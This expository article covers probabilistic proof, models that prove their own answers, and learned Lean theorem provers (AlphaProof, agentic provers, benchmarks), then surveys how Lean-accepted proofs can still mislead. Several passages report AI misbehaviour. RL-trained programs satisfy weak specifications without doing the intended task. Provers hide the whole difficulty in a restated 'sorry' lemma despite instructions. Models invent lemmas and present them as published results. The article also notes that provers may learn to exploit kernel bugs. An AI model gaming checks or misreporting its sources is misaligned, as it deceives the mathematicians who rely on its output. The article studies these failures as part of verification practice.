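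Christiano and colleagues compare a proof verifier with what they call a heuristic estimator. A verifier takes a statement and one supposed proof, and returns "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of arguments, and return a best guess between 0 and 1. A valid proof settles the matter for the verifier, whatever anyone adds later, while the estimator may have to revise its guess with each new argument. Nobody has a satisfactory estimator yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good one should have, and knew of none that satisfies them all. They don't require every valid argument to improve the guess, because they expect some to make it worse.

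Mathematicians rely heavily on such guesses. Gowers (2023) describes trying to prove that P implies Q by way of an intermediate statement R. There may be several candidates for R, and a mathematician must judge what is probably true to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. A predictor could help a great deal here even without guaranteeing that it is right, since a wrong guess wastes only the time spent on it.

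### The Miller–Rabin test

A few people have argued that a high enough probability should establish a theorem. Their best example is a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin developed from Gary Miller's work.

To test an odd number n, we divide n − 1 by 2 until we reach an odd number m. We then pick a random b between 1 and n, compute the remainder when bᵐ is divided by n, and square repeatedly modulo n until we reach the remainder for bⁿ⁻¹. If n is prime, this sequence of remainders either starts with 1 or contains n − 1 somewhere before the last term. If neither happens, n is composite, and b is called a "witness".

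Take n = 561 and b = 2. Since 560 = 16 × 35, we start with 2³⁵, which leaves remainder 263. Squaring gives 166, then 67, then 1, then 1 again. The step from 67 to 1 gives the game away. It means that 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68, but it divides neither 66 nor 68, which is impossible for a prime. (In fact, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.)

Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, proved that if n is composite, at least three quarters of the possible values of b are witnesses. The probability that none of k independent random choices of b is a witness is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for 50 choices. As long as the choices of b are random, this bound holds for every composite n, even one deliberately chosen as the worst case. Rabin stresses that "no averaging over a range of n's is necessary".

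Rabin also warns against calling a number that passes k rounds of the test "prime with probability 1 − 4⁻ᵏ", because the number is either prime or not, and the probability describes the test's random choices. To calculate how likely a number that passed is to be composite, we also need to know how common primes are among the numbers tested. Near 2²⁵⁰, about one number in 173 is prime. Under Rabin's bound, nearly three composites could still pass for every prime after three rounds, but fewer than one for every 10²⁷ primes after fifty. Selection makes the predictor's "yes" answers unreliable, but here we can calculate its effect and choose k accordingly.

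The bound also extends to conclusions that combine several results. If one result fails with probability at most p and another with probability at most q, a conclusion that needs both fails with probability at most p + q, however the errors are correlated. A theorem that relied on a million primes, each tested with fifty choices of b, would have a total error probability below 10⁻²⁴. The convolutional network has no comparable bound. Its errors depend on the pair of laws, so running it again on a pair it got wrong gives the same wrong answer.

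Nobody can devise a test like Rabin's for all implications between laws. Suppose a randomised program always halted, whatever random choices it made, and for every pair of laws gave the wrong answer with probability below one quarter. We could then run it with every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority answer, which would always be right. That would be an ordinary algorithm for deciding every implication, and none exists. Certificates avoid the problem because a program may search for one and not find it.

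### Should probable proofs count?

Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, compares Rabin's test with trial division, in which we divide n by every number up to its square root. Trial division, done correctly, proves that n is prime. But for a number of a hundred digits it takes up to 10⁵⁰ divisions, and people and computers make mistakes. Rabin's test needs far fewer calculations, so its total risk of error can be lower, even including the chance that a composite number passes the test. Yet mathematicians accept trial division as a proof and reject Rabin's test. Fallis concludes that concern for reliability can't explain this.

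Fallis also does not think that proofs are always easier to correct. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map. In another case, two groups of topologists claimed contradictory theorems, and mathematicians who examined both proofs found no mistake in either. Fallis was inclined to think that results confirmed probabilistically belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, as he wrote in *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

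Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replies that acceptable proofs, unlike probabilistic ones, let an expert become convinced just by following the steps. A list of fifty numbers that are not witnesses isn't convincing in this way, because the reader has to trust that nobody picked them for not being witnesses. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledges that his earlier work considered only the goals of individual mathematicians.

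Most people would deny that someone knows a lottery ticket has lost merely because the odds against it were enormous. Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that accepting probabilistic proofs as a source of knowledge conflicts with this judgment.

Fallis seems right that reliability alone doesn't distinguish the two methods when people carry them out. His comparison is weaker for formal proofs, because a proof checker catches most of the mistakes that make long calculations risky. Easwaran's point matters less for primality tests, which a sceptical reader can rerun with newly chosen numbers, than for neural networks, where rerunning the program gives the reader no new evidence.

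In *Theorems for a Price*, Doron Zeilberger (1993) imagines a paper from around 2100 showing that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true "with probability larger than 0.99999" and that certainty would cost ten billion dollars. He argues that mathematicians could use such a result if they stated its price. A theorem that relied on two such results would cost the sum of their prices.

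Zeilberger's working example is a class of identities for which an algorithm can find a proof by solving a system of linear equations. This can take too long when the equations contain symbols, but it is much faster when particular numbers replace the symbols. A random system with more equations than unknowns rarely has a solution, so if several of the numerical systems have one, Zeilberger takes the identity to be almost certainly true. This is strong evidence, but it depends on treating the system as random, much as the twin prime estimate depends on treating x and x + 2 as unrelated. It has no proved bound on the probability of error for each identity, unlike Rabin's test, which has one for each number.

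In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017), Zeilberger describes how he and Drew Sills disproved a conjecture of Hans Rademacher by such means. Several journals rejected the paper. A year later the two found a way to complete the proof with existing computers, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted it. Zeilberger takes this as a sign of misplaced piety, since he says the first version contained all the main ideas. He may be right about the ideas, but the example favours his view because the first version also contained a plan for a full proof, which a classifier's "yes" does not provide.

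### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues combine a learned model with a guarantee of the kind that Rabin's test has. Their model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier, a fixed program that people write and analyse by hand. The verifier must be sound, meaning that for every question and every wrong answer, no model, however powerful, can get it to accept with probability above some small bound s. The model only has to give answers that the verifier usually accepts, on questions drawn from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts with probability β on such questions, the model's answers are right with probability at least β − s.

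They tested this on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and a proof consists of two integers, −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not prove it, because every such combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, s, is therefore zero here.

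A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained only to give answers for pairs of numbers up to 10,000, was right 99.8% of the time. Training on examples with proofs gave the following results:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
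| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides with remainder. The last model is wrong 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the first. But the verifier rejects all of the last model's wrong answers, along with the 2.6% that are right but lack a valid proof. Someone who uses only the accepted answers will never use a wrong one, even on questions quite unlike those in training, though the model may produce fewer accepted proofs on such questions.

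The guarantee depends on the verifier's soundness, which someone has to prove. If a second language model does the checking, there is no such proof. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests such pairs of models but makes no formal claim of soundness, because a language model may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of its competence. Amit and colleagues also had to write a verifier for this one task and train a model to go with it. A different task would need a new verifier and a newly trained model.

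## How do learned systems produce proofs that a checker accepts?

Unlike the verifier for greatest common divisors, Lean's kernel can check proofs of any theorem stated in Lean, so the builders of a learned prover can concentrate on generating candidate proofs, even if most of them are wrong.

### Generate and check

The basic procedure is a loop. A program gives a language model a formal statement, and the model writes a candidate proof, which the kernel accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the program either discards the candidate or shows the model the error message, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the kernel accepts a proof or when time or money runs out.

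Suppose that each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. At least one of k attempts then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, the probability that 500 attempts include a correct proof is about 0.993. On average, five of the 500 are correct, and the checker identifies them. Without a checker, a user who picked one at random would be right 1% of the time. Voting can work for yes-or-no questions but hardly works for proofs, since two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely have the same text. Even a judge who recognised every correct proof and caught 95% of the wrong ones would pass about 25 wrong proofs along with the five correct ones.

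Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n attempts at a problem succeed, the usual estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success. With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for k = 10 is 0.1.

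The first formula gives the wrong answer for a set of problems if you use their average success rate. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 0.02 probability of success on half the problems and no chance on the other half. The average is 0.01, but pass@500 is about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

### Searching one tactic at a time

A model can also propose a single tactic instead of a complete proof. It reads the current proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the hypotheses available for each. A search program runs several suggested tactics in Lean, drops those that cause errors, and adds the states the others produce to a search tree. The search succeeds when it reaches a state with no goals left.

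Checking each tactic immediately can make a model much more likely to complete a proof. If a proof takes 50 tactics and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it writes the whole proof correctly in one attempt about 0.5% of the time. If it could try up to four tactics at each step and learn immediately which was right, it would succeed 99.5% of the time. That is the best case, because Lean shows only whether a tactic runs. A tactic that runs may still not lead to a proof, and then the search has to backtrack.

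Some tactics split a goal into several. A proof by induction, for instance, needs both a base case and an inductive step. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open-source prover that searches for proofs of such goals separately, using an AND-OR tree. A goal is proved if any one tactic succeeds, but a tactic that produces several goals succeeds only if the search proves all of them. Searching separately lets the prover use more of its computation on the harder goal.

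Much of this search is wasted on repetition unless the program prevents it. In one training run that Kripner and Straka examined, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path. The model also produced duplicate tactics, which left 32% of the states with fewer distinct tactics than intended. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic raised the share of problems solved by two percentage points when the search was short.

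Kripner and Straka credit Holophrasm, a program for the proof language Metamath, with the first neural version of this idea. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-f used a transformer to suggest proof steps. Another early use of learning was premise selection, in which a model picks the few library theorems likely to help with a goal. Premise selection is still necessary, though many provers now use a Mathlib search engine for it.

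### Learning from the kernel's verdict

Accepted proofs can also be used as training data. In expert iteration, a model tries to prove a large collection of formal statements, then trains on the proofs that the kernel accepts before the next round. It may then prove some statements that were too hard before, which yields new proofs to train on. Nobody has to label the proofs, and the kernel keeps invalid ones out of the training data.

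Reinforcement learning can use the failures too. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, start from a common method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of proofs for the same statement, and each receives a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The method then computes an "advantage" for the i-th proof:

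Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of tokens in proofs with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in proofs with a negative advantage. If only one proof in a group of eight is correct, the advantage is about 2.65 for that proof and about −0.38 for each of the others.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. When each attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, this happens in 92% of groups. The model therefore gets the least training signal from the hardest theorems, where it has the most to learn.

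One remedy is to select problems according to the prover's record on them. In NanoProof, the program that assigns theorems gives less weight to those the prover has proved several times in a row and those it has never proved. Kim and Yun instead extract more information from each failure. When a proof fails, they give one score to the tactics before the first error and another to everything from the error onwards. This raised one model's success rate on MiniF2F, a set of formal problems at competition and undergraduate level, from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, a harder set, there was no gain (19.1% before, 19.0% after). The modest effect is unsurprising, since a tactic can be valid without bringing the proof any closer to completion.

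A checker's reward also depends on what the model has to prove. Tan trained models to write verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the share of programs that earned the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of the rise came from programs that satisfied weak specifications without doing what the task's author wanted. After Tan filtered out tasks with weak specifications, further training with several turns of feedback raised the share from 9.7% to 31.1%.

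### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines tactic search with very large-scale reinforcement learning. It uses a transformer that takes a Lean proof state and outputs a probability for each possible tactic (the policy) and an estimate of how much of the proof remains (the value). *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark paper largely from Google DeepMind, gives the model's size as 3 billion parameters. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives it as 30 billion, probably by mistake.

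According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaProof's network first learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from human proofs in libraries like Mathlib, split into pairs of a proof state and the tactic that followed it. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which needed far more problems than people had formalised, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements. The prover can practise even on a mistranslated problem, because the kernel can still check a proof of the resulting statement. AlphaProof tried to both prove and disprove the statements, and it trained on successes of both kinds.

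Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. If the two new goals need three and seven more tactics, the score is −8 (one for the split and seven for the longer branch).

The search comes from AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the theorem, the program follows promising tactics down the tree until it reaches a state it has not yet explored.
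2. The network suggests tactics for this state, Lean runs them, and the network estimates the value of the result.
3. The program passes this value back up the path and updates the averages there.

To choose a tactic t in a state s, AlphaZero's rule takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s, t) + c × P(t | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, t)).

Here Q is the average value found so far after taking t, P is the probability from the policy, N(s) and N(s, t) count the visits to the state and to the tactic, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the program revisits a tactic, so the program tries others too. AlphaProof uses a similar rule. When several goals must all be proved, it works first on the one that looks hardest, because that goal determines the score and work on the others would be wasted if it can't be proved.

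For very hard problems, AlphaProof keeps training at test time. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and the prover trains on these and on the problem itself. This can take days per problem.

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, one short of gold. People translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the two combinatorics problems remained unsolved. The programs needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others,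 while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Whole proofs and repair

Tactic search needs special training data and close integration with Lean, whereas any language model trained on some Lean code can attempt to write a whole proof. However, a model writing a whole proof has to predict how each tactic changes the goals, because it doesn't receive the intermediate states.

Long informal reasoning helps models write proofs that a checker accepts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover all used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning that a model writes before or alongside its Lean code. Kripner and Straka list a pass@32 of 88.1% on MiniF2F for Goedel-Prover-V2 and a score of 99.6% for Seed-Prover. The slightly earlier 7-billion-parameter models in Kim and Yun's comparison scored between 46% and 57% with 32 attempts. Another option was to sample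 more proofs. Tan notes that the original Goedel-Prover made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems.

Many failed attempts are nearly right, so discarding them all wastes useful work. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) prompts the model with its previous reasoning and code, together with the compiler's errors or a reviewer's comments. Lean's error messages give the position of a mistake and often the goal at that point, so the model can repair one step and keep the rest. Successive attempts are therefore not independent. A repaired proof may be much more likely to succeed than a fresh one, but the model can also use up all its attempts patching an approach that cannot work.

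### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A long proof is easier to find in parts. Suppose a theorem follows from five lemmas, and a model proves each with probability 0.1 per attempt. Getting all five right in the same attempt takes 100,000 attempts on average. Proving them one at a time takes about 50, because the program can keep each lemma once the kernel has accepted it.

Lean's placeholder `sorry` makes it possible to check the plan before anyone has proved the lemmas. Here is the earlier proof that x\*((y\*z)\*w) = x implies ((a\*b)\*c)\*d = a, with its two intermediate laws left unproved:

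```lean
theorem four_factors (G : Type) (op : G → G → G)
    (h : ∀ x y z w : G, op x (op (op y z) w) = x) :
    ∀ a b c d : G, op (op (op a b) c) d = a := by
  have h1 : ∀ x y w : G, op x (op y w) = x := by sorry
  have h2 : ∀ x y : G, op x y = x := by sorry
  intro a b c d
  rw [h2, h2, h2]
```

The last line uses `h2` three times to remove d, c and b. Lean accepts this sketch with a warning, which confirms that the theorem follows once both gaps are filled. A prover can work on `h1` and `h2` separately, and may use `h1` to prove `h2`.

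Tan calls this kind of decomposition the core idea of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In Goedel-Architect, a 2026 system, a model draws up a graph of lemmas, separate agents try to prove them, and the model can revise the plan up to 16 times. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the sketch and calls AlphaProof to fill the gaps. The paper shows part of the system's work on a question of Paul Erdős about sums of numbers whose digits in base 3 and base 4 are all 0 or 1. AlphaProof proved three of the four lemmas. Gemini rated the fourth as too large and split it into three smaller ones, and AlphaProof then proved all the lemmas.

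A sketch can also compile without making any progress toward a proof. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best sketches for problems that the system had failed to solve, they often found the whole difficulty left in a single `sorry`, in a lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The model kept doing this even when told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as results from the literature. None of these sketches could pass as a finished proof, because they still contained `sorry`.

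The kernel can't rank unfinished sketches, because one with three of its four lemmas proved isn't necessarily closer to completion than one with none. AlphaProof Nexus uses a cheaper language model to compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Further attempts are more likely to start from higher-rated sketches. The ratings are a learned model's guesses, but they don't affect correctness, because a bad rating only misdirects the search.

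### General-purpose models as agents

By 2026, many of the strongest provers were general-purpose language models working as agents. An agent edits a Lean file over many turns, runs the compiler, searches Mathlib and decides what to do next. Some earlier systems had similar features. Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to call tools during training, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), and Harmonic's Aristotle combined tree search with a model that reasons informally.

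*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a simple agent of this kind. The model starts with a file containing the formal statement, and after every edit it sees the compiler's errors and the remaining goals. It can look up theorems and definitions or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks that the original statement is unchanged and that the proof contains no `sorry` or additional axioms. After a rejection, a language model summarizes what worked and what failed, and the agent continues from there. Successful runs involved up to 1,123 summaries and lasted up to 95 hours, and one produced a proof of 7,124 lines.

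In this loop, the model can write lemmas or search a tree, but it has no instructions to do either. It is instructed not to give up merely because a problem is open. On six open problems from Erdős's collection, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. Each attempt had the same spending limit.

Moalla and colleagues also compared their simple agent with Goedel-Architect, running both on DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the simple agent solved 598 with one attempt per problem, at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 per problem, using four runs per problem and starting from informal proofs. Its graph of lemmas evidently helped a weaker loop more than it would help the simple agent's loop.

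### How much comes from the model, the search and the computation?

Several 2026 studies changed one part of a prover at a time. The first three rows of the table use a set of 100 formal statements, half of which are research results with known proofs. FATE-X contains 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral exam.

| Change | Problem set | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
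| Stronger model, one answer without tools (Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 5) | 100 formal statements | 22.2% | 38.6% | *Formal Conjectures* |
| Access to Lean (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 100 formal statements | 26.5% | 62.0% | *Formal Conjectures* |
| 16 times as much tree search (AlphaProof) | 100 formal statements | 43.1% | 48.7% | *Formal Conjectures* |
| Library search and other tools added to the basic editing loop | 100 Putnam problems | 49 solved | 69 solved | Moalla and colleagues |
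| Summaries between attempts (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 672 Putnam problems | 554 solved | 598 solved | Moalla and colleagues |
| Stronger model in the same agent (Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol) | FATE-X | 81 solved | 90 solved | Moalla and colleagues |

The largest gain comes from access to Lean, but this row combines two changes, because a model with Lean can read error messages and also gets many turns instead of one. The jump from 22.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone to 66% for an early version of AlphaProof Nexus also combines several changes, since that system ran the model in a loop with Lean, ranked sketches, and calls to AlphaProof.

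Tsoukalas and colleagues tested how much AlphaProof and the ranked sketches contribute to their full system, which had proved nine open problems from Erdős's collection or variants of them. They ran three simpler versions on the same nine: Gemini in a plain loop with Lean, that loop with AlphaProof added, and that loop with the ranked sketches added. The plain loop solved all nine. Compared with it, the full system cost between a half and a fifth as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone and the plain loop with smaller Gemini models each solved none.

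This suggests that a strong model was necessary and that the extra machinery mostly affected cost. But the test used only nine problems, all of which the full system had already solved. That is a small sample, and it excludes any problem that the plain loop can solve and the full system can't.

The details of the loop affect how many problems an agent solves, even when the model stays the same. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit per problem, the agent that Moalla and colleagues built solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while AxProverBase, another simple agent, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, before Lean checked any of the proof. Moalla and colleagues' agent couldn't make this mistake because its file imported all of Mathlib from the start.

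The summaries clear out old material, and they worked best at moderate intervals. On the Putnam problems, the agent solved 50 when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it did so every 200. Frequent summaries discard useful context, while very long contexts seem to make the model less effective. Letting the model think longer before acting also helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of these problems at $20.63 each with low reasoning effort and 99 at $5.34 each with high effort, since it had far fewer failed compilations.

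A fixed budget can go into one long attempt or several short ones. On five of the open Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that single long attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, failures included. Groups of three attempts by the same agent cost $202 to reach at least that rate. During a long attempt, the agent can abandon one approach and start another while keeping what it has learned. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. A "pass@1" benchmark score therefore means little unless the cost of an attempt is also reported, since one attempt can be a single answer or four days of work.

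### Finding and checking counterexamples

The same loop works for refutations. For example, a model can propose a multiplication table that refutes an implication between laws, and Lean checks it. More generally, disproving a statement means proving its negation, so an agent can attempt both. The agent in *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, is allowed to prove or disprove each conjecture within a spending limit of $50 or $200. It can use Python and the computer algebra system SageMath to look for a counterexample before trying to prove anything.

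Searching for a counterexample sometimes provides a better training signal than searching for a proof. Chen and Jiang describe reinforcement learning for conjectures in graph theory, where a program builds a graph by deciding whether to include each possible edge. If the conjecture is that f(G) ≤ g(G) for every graph G, the program can use f(G) − g(G) as the reward, and a positive reward means that G is a counterexample. Graphs that come closer to violating the inequality get higher rewards, so the model can improve long before it finds a counterexample. The reward can still be misleading, because a graph that almost violates the inequality may have nothing in common with one that does, and there may be no counterexample.

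Numerical search and formal proof were both used to settle a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions, which asks whether two particular spaces of functions on groups are always the same. AlphaProof Nexus first proved a version for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, a numerical search then suggested a counterexample based on the group with three elements. The search used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the counterexample still had to be proved. The researchers wrote a formal statement that the candidate refutes the conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it.

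Refutations are also useful inside a longer proof. When Gemini proposes a false lemma, AlphaProof can sometimes refute it, and the refutation is added to Gemini's instructions so that the search doesn't spend days trying to prove the lemma.

### When the search finds nothing

After 500 independent failed attempts to prove a statement, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.6%. If it is 0.5%, another thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed. If it is one in a million, a 95% chance of finding a proof would take about three million attempts. The chance could also be zero, because the statement is false or can't be proved from Lean's axioms. Unless a disproof turns up, the failures look the same in all these cases, and no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists.

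An unsuccessful search typically stops at a set limit. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their full system on 353 formal statements of problems from Erdős's collection, with a limit of 3,000 rounds for each. The 344 failed searches don't show whether those statements are true. Even when a theorem is known, a search may fail because the formal statement is wrong. *Formal Conjectures* reports that four of the 100 statements used in the table are unprovable as written, so no prover could have scored above 96.

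Practical obstacles can also look like mathematical ones. AlphaProof Nexus proved its answer to the question about digits in base 3 and base 4. But when Moalla and colleagues ran their own agent on the question sixteen times with the same Gemini model, every attempt ended because Lean timed out.

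## What can still be wrong when a checker accepts a proof?

Even when a search ends with a proof that Lean accepts, people can be mistaken about what it proves, or about whether it proves anything. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena Project blog, proposed four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem must be right because Lean has checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
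2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard was responding to OpenAI's release a month earlier of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Eight days after his post, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Mathematicians answered all four questions about the proof within about a day.

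These questions matter most for proofs that nobody has read. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if no model intends to cheat, because a prover that learns from Lean's verdicts can learn to exploit bugs in Lean.

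### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. With different names, it is:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Here `Prop` is Lean's type of statements and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, which in Lean includes 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, the equation becomes 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which holds, so the statement is false. As with 2 + 2 = 5, the file still compiles because it contains no proof. Requiring x, y and z to be positive would fix the statement.

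This error could not mislead anyone for long, since a false statement has no valid proof. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone typed n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a short proof based on Fermat's own argument for that case, and the theorem in the file might still be named Fermat's Last Theorem.

Stating the Riemann hypothesis was the easy part. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½.

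Mathlib already contained this statement. Sutherland (2026) reproduces the definition in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then s has real part ½. The formula uses n + 1 because n can be 0. The definition excludes s = 1 because ζ has no value there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input. The Lean and Mathlib communities noted in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted this definition.

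Other famous statements take far more code. A formal statement depends on the definition of every term in it, and on the definitions behind those. Mathlib has the definitions needed for the Riemann hypothesis but not for the Hodge conjecture, a problem about which features of a geometric shape come from smaller shapes inside it defined by polynomial equations. For instance, Mathlib lacks the cycle class map, the function that connects the smaller shapes with those features. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib and included no attempt at a proof.

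The classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Stating it requires defining every family and every sporadic group, and most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib. When the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof in October 2026, the file with the statement imported over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

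He considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If a faulty definition dropped one sporadic group from the list, the classification would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a faulty definition made one entry on the list too broad, proving that every finite simple group is on the list would become easier, and Lean would accept the proof. Someone has to read the definitions to rule out the second kind of error.

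Misstatements can be very common in autoformalisation, where a machine does the translating. In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes much harsher verdicts from members of the Lean community who had looked at the code. The Meta group reported formalising 56% of one book's target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. The group had mostly used other models to check that the translations were faithful.

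### Does the code compile?

Compiling the largest Lean projects takes a very large computer. In September 2026 Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, because AI-generated code can in theory do anything when it runs, including delete files. The machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

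Alpöge's proof is longer still, at about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file without errors on 20 November, the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had reported doing the same. They also obtained identical copies of the exported proof, a plain record of all the definitions and proofs that other programs can check without running the Lean source. This record is about 62 gigabytes when unpacked.

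The check marks in Lean's editor are not enough to verify a proof from an untrusted source. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made the editor mark a nonsensical proof as correct.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A file can compile and display the right theorem while proving a different one. In an example Rute (2025) posted on the Lean community's forum, a file redefines + to mean multiplication, which makes 1 + 0 = 0 provable because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, and the usual checks, including `#print axioms`, find nothing wrong. The kernel is correct to accept the proof, since the statement it checked is a true one about multiplication.

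The remedy is for someone other than the prover to write the theorem statement in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Preferably, the file imports only Mathlib. A program called Comparator then checks that the submitted project proves the same theorem, with the same definitions, and uses no additional axioms in the proof.

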